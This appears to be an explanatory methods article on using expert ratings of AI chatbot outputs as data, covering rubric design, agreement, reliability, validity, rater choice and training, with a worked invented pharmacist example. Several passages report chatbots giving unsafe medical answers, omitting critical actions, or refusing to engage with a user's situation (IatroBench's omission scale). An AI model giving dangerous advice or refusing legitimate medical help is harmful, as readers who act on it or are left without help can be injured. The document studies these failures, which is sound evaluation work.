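# Expert ratings of AI outputs as data: collecting them, measuring agreement and using them in statistical analysis

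## What expert ratings of AI outputs are and how they enter an analysis

Expert ratings of AI outputs are judgments that qualified people record about material an AI system has written. For example, a physician might mark a chatbot's answer to a patient as acceptable or not, or a pharmacist might score a set of dosing instructions. Each piece of rated material is an *output*, usually a single answer or conversation, and each recorded judgment, such as accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5, is a *field*. Developers use these ratings to train and filter models, and researchers use them to compare systems.

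Experts are needed to rate chatbot answers because many of the questions people ask have no single correct answer. A medical licensing exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results and has one correct option, so a computer can mark the answer. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, used questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" These leave out most of what a doctor would want to know, and they have many acceptable answers and far more bad ones. Clinicians can write down some of the bad answers in advance, as is done in OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. Draelos and colleagues object that such a list misses most of the dangerous things a chatbot could write.

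In mental health, a right answer is even harder to define. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that psychiatry has no biological test to settle whether a reply was good, and that its consequences may take months or years to appear. Evaluation therefore relies on the judgment of people who treat psychiatric patients.

### The table of ratings

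Ratings usually go into a long table with one row for every combination of output, expert and field. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 replies from four language models on eight fields, which makes 360 × 3 × 8 = 8,640 rows. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) put 60 questions about painful diabetic nerve damage to five chatbots. Five pain-medicine professionals each rated all 300 answers, so the yes/no safety field alone fills 1,500 rows. A table can also cover many outputs with only one rater for each. Draelos and colleagues collected 888 answers and had one physician rate the answers to each question.

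The worked calculations from here on use a smaller table, which is invented. It holds 200 chatbot answers to questions about medicines, 100 from system A and 100 from system B. Each answer responds to a different question, and a random draw decided which system received which question, so neither had the harder set except by luck. Pharmacists mark the answers in two fields: *unsafe* (yes or no, with yes for an answer that could harm a reader who acted on it) and *accuracy* (1 to 5, with 5 for fully correct and complete). The number of pharmacists per answer varies from one calculation to the next. A few rows might look like this:

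| Output | System | Expert | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A | Pharmacist 1 | unsafe | no |
| 17 | A | Pharmacist 1 | accuracy | 4 |
| 17 | A | Pharmacist 2 | unsafe | no |
| 17 | A | Pharmacist 2 | accuracy | 3 |
| 142 | B | Pharmacist 1 | unsafe | yes |
| 142 | B | Pharmacist 1 | accuracy | 4 |

Answer 142 has a good accuracy score and a "yes" for unsafe. Both ratings can be correct, because an answer can give the right dose of ibuprofen but leave out the warning for people who take a blood thinner.

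### Accuracy, alignment and risk

Most fields record one of three kinds of judgment. An *accuracy rating* is a judgment of whether the output is correct. A pharmacist, for example, gives a low score to an answer that puts the maximum daily dose of paracetamol at 6 grams. An *alignment rating* is a judgment of whether the output conforms to a stated standard, such as a clinical guideline, a policy or a set of values. If a company's policy requires its chatbot to send every question about stopping a prescription medicine to a doctor, the expert checks whether the answer did so. A *risk rating* is a judgment of the harm an output could cause, usually its severity, its likelihood or both. One example Draelos and colleagues gave their physicians was a chatbot recommending salty broth during an illness, which could harm a one-week-old baby.

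An output can do well on one of these and badly on another. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, built chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases and instructed them to follow German clinical guidelines strictly. One chatbot answered that no JAK inhibitor, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The answer was aligned with the guideline but out of date, because regulators had since approved such drugs for the disease. Gu and colleagues similarly kept safety and accuracy in separate fields, because a largely correct answer can still be dangerous if it omits the advice to seek urgent care.

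You can't always tell from a field's name which kind of judgment it holds. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, four pharmacy experts and 33 pharmacy interns in Riyadh rated ChatGPT's instructions for three medicines. The "correctness" field was defined as correct information similar to that in CareNotes, a commercial collection of patient leaflets. This makes it partly an alignment rating, because an instruction that was right where the leaflet was wrong could lose marks.

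### What a rating consists of

The property that researchers want a field to capture is its *construct*. The accuracy of an answer is a construct, and the 4 in the table is only a number that somebody recorded. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as raters, gives the usual definition of measurement error as the difference between the observed score and the concept it should represent. This error has two parts, so that

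observed rating = value of the construct + systematic error + random error,

or *x* = *t* + *s* + *e*. Suppose that answer 17 deserves a 4 under the *rubric*, the written rules that tell experts what each value of a field means. Pharmacist 2 scores about one point lower than the rubric calls for, whatever the answer, so *s* = −1. Late in the afternoon this pharmacist also misreads a sentence, which costs the answer another point (*e* = −1). The recorded value is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. On another day, without the misreading, it would be 3. If the same pharmacist could rate the answer afresh many times, the random errors would cancel and the average would settle at 3. It would never reach 4.

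*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes random error as coming from sources such as ambiguous text and inconsistent judgment, and as shifting ratings in no particular direction. Systematic error shifts them in the same direction each time. Colleagues with other habits can partly offset one expert's systematic error, such as the habit of Pharmacist 2, but adding more experts of the same kind does not help when they all share the error.

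*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like a shared error of this sort. Physicians scored AI-written and doctor-written answers to the same 150 patient questions. Those who did not know the source scored the two kinds about equally, while those who knew it scored the AI answers lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. The two groups were made up of different physicians, so part of the difference could come from who was in each group. General strictness cannot explain the difference, though, because a strict physician would have marked down both kinds of answer.

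The addition applies only loosely to a yes/no field, where an error is a wrong mark rather than an amount added to a score. Random error causes wrong marks with no pattern, while systematic error makes one kind of wrong mark more common, as when a cautious pharmacist keeps marking harmless answers unsafe.

The formula also assumes that *t* exists, and Jafari and colleagues doubt this for mental health. They interviewed their three psychiatrists about the scores and concluded that the disagreements came from coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which they describe as safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. On that view, the average of the three scores may match nobody's idea of a good reply. Three psychiatrists are enough to show that such disagreement occurs, which is all Jafari and colleagues claim, but too few to show how common it is. An analyst can keep the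 formula if the rubric specifies whose standard counts, but the ratings then measure a narrower construct. That is easy to accept for "could this dose harm the reader?" and much harder for "is this a good reply to someone who has lost hope?"

### Agreement, reliability and validity

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often, or how closely, different experts give the same output the same value. Several coefficients measure it. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between outputs and not differences between or within raters:

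reliability = variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + variance from raters and random error).

If real differences between answers contribute a variance of 0.9 and the raters add 0.6, reliability is 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.60. If the same pharmacists then rate a batch of answers that are nearly all equally good, so that the variance between answers falls to 0.1 while the raters still add 0.6, reliability drops to 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.14. Reliability therefore depends on both the raters and the outputs they rate. High agreement does not guarantee high reliability. Two pharmacists who give every answer a 4 agree perfectly, but their ratings cannot distinguish a better answer from a worse one.

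*Validity* is whether a rating measures the construct that its users claim it measures, and experts can agree on ratings that aren't valid. Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a medicine in March, but five pharmacists are still using a reference sheet printed in January. A chatbot's answer gives the old maximum, and all five check it against the sheet and record a 5. They agree completely, and they are all wrong. No agreement statistic could detect this error, because comparing experts with one another exposes only the errors on which they differ. Finding it requires checking whether the sheet is current.

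Real studies have milder versions of this problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, had five dental clinicians rate answers about mouth ulcers using the same manual and checklists. The checklists called for a professional assessment once an ulcer had lasted more than two weeks, whereas some guidance sets the referral threshold at three. Two weeks is a defensible, cautious choice, but clinicians who apply the same rule will tend to agree whether or not it is the best one. Wang and colleagues write that their agreement coefficients "do not validate the underlying constructs". The shared distortion can also come from the material being rated. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, discusses tests in which AI agents deal with simulated customers who behave unlike real ones. Raters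 may agree perfectly about those sessions, but the result is then "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing". The same could happen with a panel of pharmacists if a researcher made up the questions and they were unlike any that patients ask.

Low reliability limits validity, even though high reliability does not establish it, because a rating that is mostly random error cannot closely track the construct it is meant to measure.

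Since there is no answer key, researchers have to support validity with indirect evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists some forms of this evidence, drawing on work by Jacobs and Wallach. Content validity means that the field covers all relevant aspects of the construct. For the pharmacists' accuracy field, a researcher would check that the rubric covers interactions and pregnancy as well as dose. Convergent validity means that the ratings correlate with other measurements of the construct, such as a line-by-line check of each answer against the official product information. Hypothesis validity means that the ratings are consistent with what people already know. A researcher could test it by planting errors in some answers and checking whether their scores fall. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) notes that a measurement instrument valid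 in one context may not be valid in another. A rubric that worked for questions about painkillers needs to be checked again before anyone uses it for chemotherapy.

### Outcome or explanatory variable

Ratings can enter a statistical analysis as the *outcome variable*, which the analyst wants to explain, or as an *explanatory variable*, which the analyst uses to explain the outcome.

An analyst who wants to know which system gives safer answers uses the rating as the outcome and the system as the explanatory variable. Draelos and colleagues did this with four chatbots, in versions that were public in late 2024. Physicians marked 21.6% of Claude's answers as problematic, the lowest share of the four, and 43.2% of Llama's, the highest. In the invented table, the matching question is whether system A or system B gives fewer unsafe answers.

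To study whether people decide worse after reading a less accurate answer, a researcher uses the expert rating as the explanatory variable. In the main part of their study, Shekar and colleagues had four physicians judge the accuracy of 150 answers from GPT-3, an early language model, as yes, maybe or no. They sorted the answers into a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy group and showed a sample to lay participants, who did not know the source. On a five-point scale, the participants rated the trustworthiness of low-accuracy answers at 4.06 on average and that of high-accuracy answers at 4.26, a small difference. Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found a large difference in *But it sounded confident*, where 115 participants trusted inaccurate chatbot answers about two points less than accurate ones on a seven-point scale.

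The two results seem to conflict, perhaps partly because "inaccurate" meant different things. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write wrong answers on purpose and classified the answers themselves, without a clinician. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, one "yes" and three "maybes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so that group may have included answers that no physician considered wrong. Lay readers could well notice a blatant error but miss a debatable one. This explanation is a guess, since the studies differ in other ways too. Still, when a rating is used to explain another result, the first thing to check is what the raters, expert or not, required before giving an answer the lower value.

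Both studies recorded attitudes and intentions. Some evidence about actual decisions comes from tools that advise clinicians. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found thirteen studies that analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Incorrect advice often lowered the users' diagnostic performance, and experts were less likely to follow it.

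The same column of ratings can be the outcome in one analysis and an explanatory variable in another. Pharmacists' accuracy scores are the outcome in a comparison of systems A and B. If the table also records what a reader of each answer then decided, the scores can be used to explain those decisions. Error in the scores distorts the results of the two analyses in different ways.

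## Defining the fields for accuracy, alignment and risk

Some of the error in a set of ratings arises before any expert reads an answer, when a researcher writes the question for each field and chooses which values it accepts. A field such as "How accurate is this answer, from 1 to 5?" doesn't specify whether one wrong sentence in ten should lower the score by one point or three, whether a missing warning counts, or what a pharmacist should enter for a medicine they have never dispensed. If the rubric doesn't cover these cases, each pharmacist will decide for themselves, and the ratings will differ for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

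### What counts as one unit

An expert can rate a whole answer, each claim in it, or each recommendation in it, and this choice can change which system looks better. Suppose system A makes 5 claims per answer and system B makes 15. In 100 answers from each system, A makes 20 false claims, each in a different answer, and B makes 30, spread over 25 answers. Then 4% of A's claims are false (20 of 500), compared with 2% of B's (30 of 1,500), but 20% of A's answers contain a false claim, compared with 25% of B's. The second comparison matters more to someone who reads one answer and acts on it.

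*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses expert ratings of single recommendations. Its benchmark has 100 cases based on written consultations in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions, giving 12,747 ratings. When an AI system is scored, a language model checks which of these actions the system's answer recommends. Because the experts rate actions, new systems can be scored without collecting more expert ratings.

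The physicians could mark actions as alternatives to one another, so that an answer recommending one of two equally good antibiotics would not lose marks for leaving out the other. An answer that names the right medicine with a different dose gets half credit.

### False statements and omissions

The accuracy field in the invented pharmacist table has the fault of combining correctness with completeness. It reserves a 5 for answers that are fully correct and complete, so a 3 could mean that the answer contains something false or that it leaves something out. An expert can see a false statement in the answer itself, but to notice an omission, they need an idea of what the answer should have contained, and two experts may have different ideas.

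*IatroBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle medical requests, therefore has two scales. Omission harm runs from 0, where the user has a workable way forward, to 4, where the model refuses to engage with the situation at all. Commission harm runs from 0 to 3, where the model wrote something severely dangerous and possibly lethal. A 4 for omission is not necessarily worse than a 3 for commission, and a sum of the two scores would be hard to interpret.

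Wu and colleagues put both kinds of harm on one 9-point scale. The physicians judged whether the expected benefit of an action outweighed its expected harm, and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be. The rating then determines what counts as an error:

| Rating of the action | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | leaving it out | severe |
| 8 | leaving it out | moderate |
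| 7 | leaving it out | mild |
| 4 to 6 | nothing (uncertain or evenly balanced) | none |
| 3 | recommending it | mild |
| 2 | recommending it | moderate |
| 1 | recommending it | severe |

The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the AI systems in the main analysis. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a field that recorded only false statements would have missed most of them. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

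I would not carry the 80% over to other settings, though.

The share depends on the length of the list of expected actions. The automated matching was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it but didn't state it.

Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance among the three physicians on appropriate and inappropriate actions, where "concordant" means that all three ratings fell within a 3-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as concordant, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. This makes the 95.5% good evidence that the physicians agreed on what a doctor should do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how bad a mistake would be. By a stricter measure, the ratings were identical or nearly so, as with 8, 8 and 9, for 84% of actions. The researchers were cautious about severity, counting an error as severe only if all three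 physicians rated it so and otherwise moving it down a tier.

### Naming the standard

An alignment rating can be interpreted only if the rubric specifies the standard and its version. Suppose version 2 of a company's chatbot policy allows the chatbot to state the maximum dose of an over-the-counter painkiller, but version 3 requires it to refer the question to a pharmacist. An answer that states the dose complies with version 2 but violates version 3. If one pharmacist rates the answer using version 2 and another uses version 3, they will record "yes" and "no", and both will be correct. An analyst who sees only a column called "aligned" will think the pharmacists disagreed about the answer, when they were applying different policies.

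Medical guidelines raise the same problem, and several may apply at once. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, ranks the guidelines. One of its general criteria is whether the system gives priority to Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, and so on outwards. A rubric also needs a value for outputs that the standard doesn't cover. Without a "not covered" option, some experts will mark such an output as compliant because it breaks no rule, and others as non-compliant because no rule supports it.

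Naming the standard also keeps alignment separate from accuracy and risk. The chatbot that followed an outdated German guideline on JAK inhibitors should get a "yes" for alignment and a low score for accuracy, and an analyst needs both ratings to see what went wrong. However, giving each measure its own column doesn't guarantee that raters will judge them separately. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, which covers 110 chatbot answers to questions about vascular surgery and anaesthesia, has one field for agreement with guidelines and another for the severity of clinical risk. Exact agreement between raters was 98.2% on both. When an anaesthesiologist rated 25 of the answers again, there was one disagreement in each field, both on the same answer. The raters may have been making one judgment and entering it twice, though it is hard to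 be sure with so few low scores.

### Severity and likelihood

Risk depends on both the probability of harm and its severity, and a single "how risky?" field leaves each expert to decide how to weigh them. An answer that leaves out the warning about blood thinners could cause a serious bleed, but only in the few readers who take one. An answer that suggests taking ibuprofen on an empty stomach might give many readers mild stomach pain. A pharmacist who thinks of the worst outcome will rate the first answer riskier, while one who thinks of the usual outcome may choose the second. Zheng and colleagues use separate criteria for whether the probability of harm is low and whether its severity is low.

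The likelihood field should also specify which group of people it covers. "How likely is harm?" could refer to everyone who sees the answer, everyone who acts on it, or only the patients at special risk. "Of 1,000 adults who follow this answer, how many would be harmed?" is harder to answer, but the pharmacists would all be estimating harm for the same group.

With two scores in hand, it is tempting to multiply them. The trouble is that scores like these are *ordinal*: a 4 is worse than a 3, but nothing fixes how much worse. Any other set of rising numbers would describe the same judgments equally well. Suppose one researcher numbers the five severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another numbers them 1, 2, 4, 8, 16:

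| Answer | Severity level | Likelihood score | Product with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | fourth | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Y | third | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

Y is riskier by the first numbering and X by the second, although the pharmacists' judgements are the same in both. The product of likelihood and severity has a fixed meaning only if both are real quantities. If 2 in 1,000 readers would each be ill for 10 days, the expected harm is 0.002 × 10 = 0.02 days of illness per reader. Experts can rarely give such numbers with confidence. When they can't, it is better to report the likelihood and severity scores side by side.

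Numerical severity weights raise the same issue. In their overall score, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. They chose these weights by searching for values at which the ranking of the AI systems was stable. That is a sensible way to build a ranking, but it doesn't mean that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

### Scales of 1 to 5 and lists of yes/no criteria

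*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a scoping review of health care studies, found that most evaluations use rating scales such as 1 to 5 or rubrics that the researchers devised themselves. Some studies reported that raters interpreted the same criterion differently or had trouble telling neighbouring values apart.

Written descriptions of each value help if they cover every case. In *Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of headache management, a diagnostic accuracy rating of 3 means that an answer is about equally accurate and inaccurate, 4 means more than 75% accurate, and 5 means completely accurate. An answer that is 65% accurate does not clearly fit any of these ratings. Percentages also give every mistake the same weight, so an answer with 19 correct statements and one that recommends a lethal dose is 95% accurate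 and is rated 4.

The alternative is to break the judgment into many small ones. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example. Zheng and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something an answer should or should not do, and carries positive or negative points. The points for the criteria an answer meets are added up and converted to a common scale to give its score.

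Most of these criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. Physicians marked these as met or not met for a large set of AI answers, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians, with one row for each physician and each combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Usually two physicians judged each combination, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement therefore persists even with a yes/no format. Most of it depends on the particular case, so better wording of the criteria would remove only a little.

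A checklist records *why* an answer scored badly. If the item "warns people who take blood thinners" is marked "not met", readers can see what the answer left out, which a 2 for accuracy would not show. Adding up the points loses this information. Suppose a checklist gives 8 points for the blood-thinner warning, 5 for the correct dose, 4 for saying when to see a doctor and 3 for plain language. An answer with everything except the warning gets 12 of 20, and so does an answer with only the warning and the advice about seeing a doctor. HealthBench has no minimum that an answer must reach, so points for other items can make up for a dangerous omission.

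Zheng and colleagues instead give each case 30 yes/no criteria of equal weight, and an answer earns nothing until it meets 10 of them. They based this threshold on physicians' answers to 285 of the cases, which met 10.19 criteria on average. These low totals probably reflect limited coverage more than mistakes, since a busy doctor doesn't try to cover everything. The same yes/no marks also give quite different totals under different rules. The 11 language models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but scored only 17.8 to 32.9 out of 100 with the threshold. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious an error is.

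A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so length can raise a score without making the answer more useful. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor built on 525 conversations with clinicians, includes a length-adjusted score. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports this score on a scale of 0 to 100.

Checklists also take a long time to write. A physician took 8 to 16 hours to write a case for *ClinConsensus* and its criteria. At that rate, the 200 questions in the pharmacist example would take 1,600 to 3,200 hours. A researcher with less time available could write five or six yes/no criteria that apply to every medicine question and keep one overall accuracy score. With either approach, the separate *unsafe* field should stay, to catch dangers that are not on the list.

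Whatever the format, the same experts can agree much more on one field than on another, so good agreement on one is little evidence of good agreement on the next. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct and how difficult the questions were. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance, was 0.598 for correctness but only 0.208 for difficulty. The two calculations treat the distance between ratings differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

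### When two values are both reasonable

Sometimes an expert thinks that "yes" and "no" are both defensible. For example, an answer might tell readers to "check with a pharmacist if you take other medicines" without mentioning blood thinners. If the rubric doesn't specify whether a general warning is enough, the expert could reasonably rate the answer as safe or unsafe. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy*. They distinguish *forced choice*, where the rater must pick one value, from a *response set*, where the rater lists every value that could reasonably apply.

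Forced choice can create apparent disagreement between raters who hold the same opinion of an answer. If two pharmacists both consider "yes" and "no" equally reasonable, and each picks one at random, they will record different values half the time.

Guerdan and colleagues break the recorded ratings down into three steps. Imagine 100 pharmacists who rate the answer above:

1. *Interpretation.* After careful reading, 20 would accept only "yes" (unsafe), 50 only "no", and 30 would accept either.
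2. *Error.* Two of the 30 read too quickly and overlook the case for "yes". Now 20 accept only "yes", 52 only "no", and 28 either.
3. *Forced selection.* The 28 have to pick, and split evenly. The table records 34 "yes" and 66 "no".

In symbols, **O** = **F**(**E***θ*\*), where *θ*\* holds the shares from the first step, **E** the probabilities of each error, **F** the probabilities of picking each value from a set, and **O** the shares that end up in the data. The analyst sees only **O**. The same 34 and 66 would result if 34 pharmacists were sure that the answer was unsafe and 66 were sure that it wasn't. If the 28 had all picked "yes" to be cautious, the table would show 48 "yes" ratings instead of 34. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without any errors, forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the rubric specifies what to do when several values seem right. For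 example, the rubric could add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

This matters especially when researchers use expert ratings to choose an *automated judge*, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. They usually pick the model whose ratings best match people's forced choices. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that this method could lead to a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one picked using response sets. A model's response sets may match people's even when its forced choices differ in doubtful cases, so comparing forced choices can underrate the model.

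The 31% figure is the worst case and rests partly on simulation. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume a range for how often someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. Their model also assumes that all raters resolve doubt about a given output in the same way, which would be false for a panel with one very cautious pharmacist. Still, the mechanism is hard to dispute, and asking the expert an extra question takes little effort.

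### "Cannot judge" and missing values

"Cannot judge" should be a separate value with no number attached, because an expert who lacks the knowledge or information to judge an answer differs from one who knows enough to find two values reasonable. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists rated statements about chatbot answers as 1 for disagree, 2 for unsure and 3 for agree. With this coding, an answer averages 2 if four psychiatrists are unsure about it, but also if two consider it accurate and two inaccurate. The first case needs a better-informed rater, while the second needs a discussion.

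How the analyst handles these values can change the result. Suppose a pharmacist marks 20 of system A's 100 answers as unsafe and 70 as safe, and cannot judge 10. If the analyst drops the 10, the unsafe rate is 20 ÷ 90 = 22%. The rate across all 100 answers would be 20% if those 10 were all safe and 30% if they were all unsafe. Dropping them is harmless only if they resemble the other 90, and they may well not, since experts are more likely to be unable to judge answers about rare medicines.

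A blank cell is ambiguous too. The pharmacist may have skipped the question, the question may not apply, or nobody may have assigned that answer to that pharmacist. Each case needs its own code, and that code should never be zero, because software will include the zero when it calculates averages.

### A data dictionary for the pharmacists' ratings

A *data dictionary* is a document that defines every field and column in a dataset. The pharmacist example could use the fields below. Every field except *unsafe_other* also accepts "cannot judge".

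| Field | Question | Permitted values | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | How correct and complete is the answer? | 1 to 5, each with a written description | higher is better |
| false_statement | Does it state anything false? | yes, no | yes is worse |
| omission | Does it leave out an item on the checklist? | yes, no | yes is worse |
| follows_policy | Does it comply with version 3 of the chatbot policy? | yes, no, not covered | yes is better |
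| unsafe | Could it harm a reader who acted on it? | yes, no | yes is worse |
| unsafe_other | Would the opposite mark for *unsafe* also be reasonable? | yes, no, not applicable | none |
| severity | How bad is the worst plausible harm? | none, mild, moderate, severe | later is worse |
| likelihood | Of 1,000 readers who act on it, how many would suffer that harm? | under 1, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, 100 or more, not applicable | higher is worse |

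The field *unsafe_other* turns a forced choice into a response set. If a pharmacist marks an answer unsafe but says the opposite mark would also be reasonable, the set contains both values. Analyses that need a single yes/no value can still use the original mark. The direction column prevents the common mistake of averaging accuracy and likelihood without reversing one of them. That average would be meaningless because a high number is good for accuracy and bad for likelihood.

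Each row of the table then holds one value, along with the circumstances in which the pharmacist gave it:

| Column | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| output | 142 | matching ratings of the same answer |
| system | B | comparing systems |
| expert | Pharmacist 1 | checking for strictness |
| field | unsafe | finding the question in the dictionary |
| value | yes | the analysis itself |
| rubric_version | 1.2 | separating ratings from before and after a change of rules |
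| order | 37th answer | checking whether ratings drift as the pharmacist gets tired |
| time | 14 March, 16:20 | spotting answers rated in a few seconds |
| reason | "no warning about blood thinners" | seeing whether two experts objected to the same thing |

Identifiers should be codes rather than the wording of the question. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria have only 30 different texts, so grouping the judgments by text would merge criteria that the dataset keeps separate.

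Many researchers keep only the average rating for each answer. In *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication*, for example, two experts rated chatbot answers on a 3-point scale, and the analysis used their average score. An average of 2 can mean that both experts gave a 2, or that one gave a 1 and the other a 3. With five pharmacists, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and of 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 both average 4, but the single 1 may come from the only pharmacist who noticed a dangerous drug interaction.

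The average also hides who did the rating, so an analyst who has only averages can't detect a strict rater or correct for one. If Pharmacist 2, who scores a point too low, rated most of system A's answers and few of system B's, A will look worse than it is. With the individual rows, the analyst can estimate Pharmacist 2's strictness from answers that several pharmacists rated and correct for it.

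## Choosing, training and blinding the experts

Clearly defining the fields removes only some of the error in ratings. The rest depends on who the raters are, how they learned to use the rubric and what they know about each output.

### Who counts as an expert

Different fields can require different experts. A hospital pharmacist can judge whether a dose is safe, but the employee who wrote the chatbot policy may be a better judge of *follows_policy*, and a patient knows best whether the answer is understandable. To choose raters for a field, a researcher can identify the worst mistake it should catch and ask what a rater must know to notice it. For an answer about ibuprofen, the rater might need to know about the danger to people who take blood thinners.

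Experience matters more for some rating tasks than for others. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience compare physicians' answers to 70 medication questions with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, an old model. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, so the least experienced doctor was good enough for that task. They differed more on factual errors. The most experienced doctor found them in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the least experienced in 32 and the third in 23. With only one doctor at each level, these counts may reflect personal habits as much as experience.

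Raters' areas of expertise can also affect their scores. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives and a sports scientist scored AI-written simplifications above human-written ones, while a geriatrician's scores for the two did not differ significantly.

Self-declared expertise is a poor basis for choosing raters. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) decided whether "they" was singular or plural in a text. Those who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and the others 69.0%. A group of local students reached 80.8%. A better way to choose raters is to give every candidate the same 20 answers, some with planted errors, and see who finds the errors.

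### Experts, beginners and crowd workers

Beginners often give higher scores than experts. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a language model's explanations of how two image-processing networks work. Beginners scored the explanations higher than experts did on all seven measures, including correctness and coherence. For one network, the overall averages on a five-point scale were 4.17 for beginners and 3.76 for experts. For the other, they were 4.40 and 3.75.

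I would not put much weight on the seven measures all differing in the same direction. Only nine people rated each system, so one generous beginner could have raised all seven. The reliability of a single rating was also only about 0.06. Chouman and colleagues attribute this low reliability to the experts' stricter standards, but those can explain only a small part of it. The groups differed by about half a point on average, but more than a fifth of the pairs of ratings were at least two points apart.

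*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with crowd workers on 200 human-written conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The crowd gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 items. In one set of conversations, experts considered some responses dismissive. For 48% of these, at least one crowd worker thought the response validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

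Brief training did not close the gap. One group of crowd workers trained for an hour before judging, among other things, whether a response explored the other person's feelings. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 on this item, but agreement between the crowd workers and the experts was only 0.51.

Crowd workers may also fail to distinguish between the criteria they rate, as happened when they rated summaries on four criteria in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026). Their agreement with experts on consistency was −0.35, which is worse than chance, while a language model's was 0.65.

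Experts are not the right raters for every field. In part of the data that Kumar and colleagues used, the people who had shared their problems also rated the responses. On six of nine items, their ratings were closer to the crowd's than to the experts'. Kumar and colleagues point out that the crowd and the people who shared their problems may both simply have been generous. But if the construct is whether a person *felt* understood, that person's own rating is hard to overrule, though a patient's impression does not have the same authority on whether a dose is dangerous.

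### A training session, step by step

Gu and colleagues compared five chatbots on painful diabetic nerve damage and describe their reviewers' training in some detail. The five reviewers were a chief physician with 27 years of experience, three less senior doctors and a nurse.

A training session can start with anchor examples, which are outputs with agreed ratings and an explanation of each rating. The manual that Wang and colleagues gave their dental clinicians included worked examples. The most useful anchors are close to the boundary between two ratings. In the rubric that Gu and colleagues used, an answer was unsafe only if it could cause harm in a specific and plausible way. Under that rule, advice to soak a numb foot in warm water is unsafe because the patient may not feel a burn, but an answer that only frightens the patient is not unsafe.

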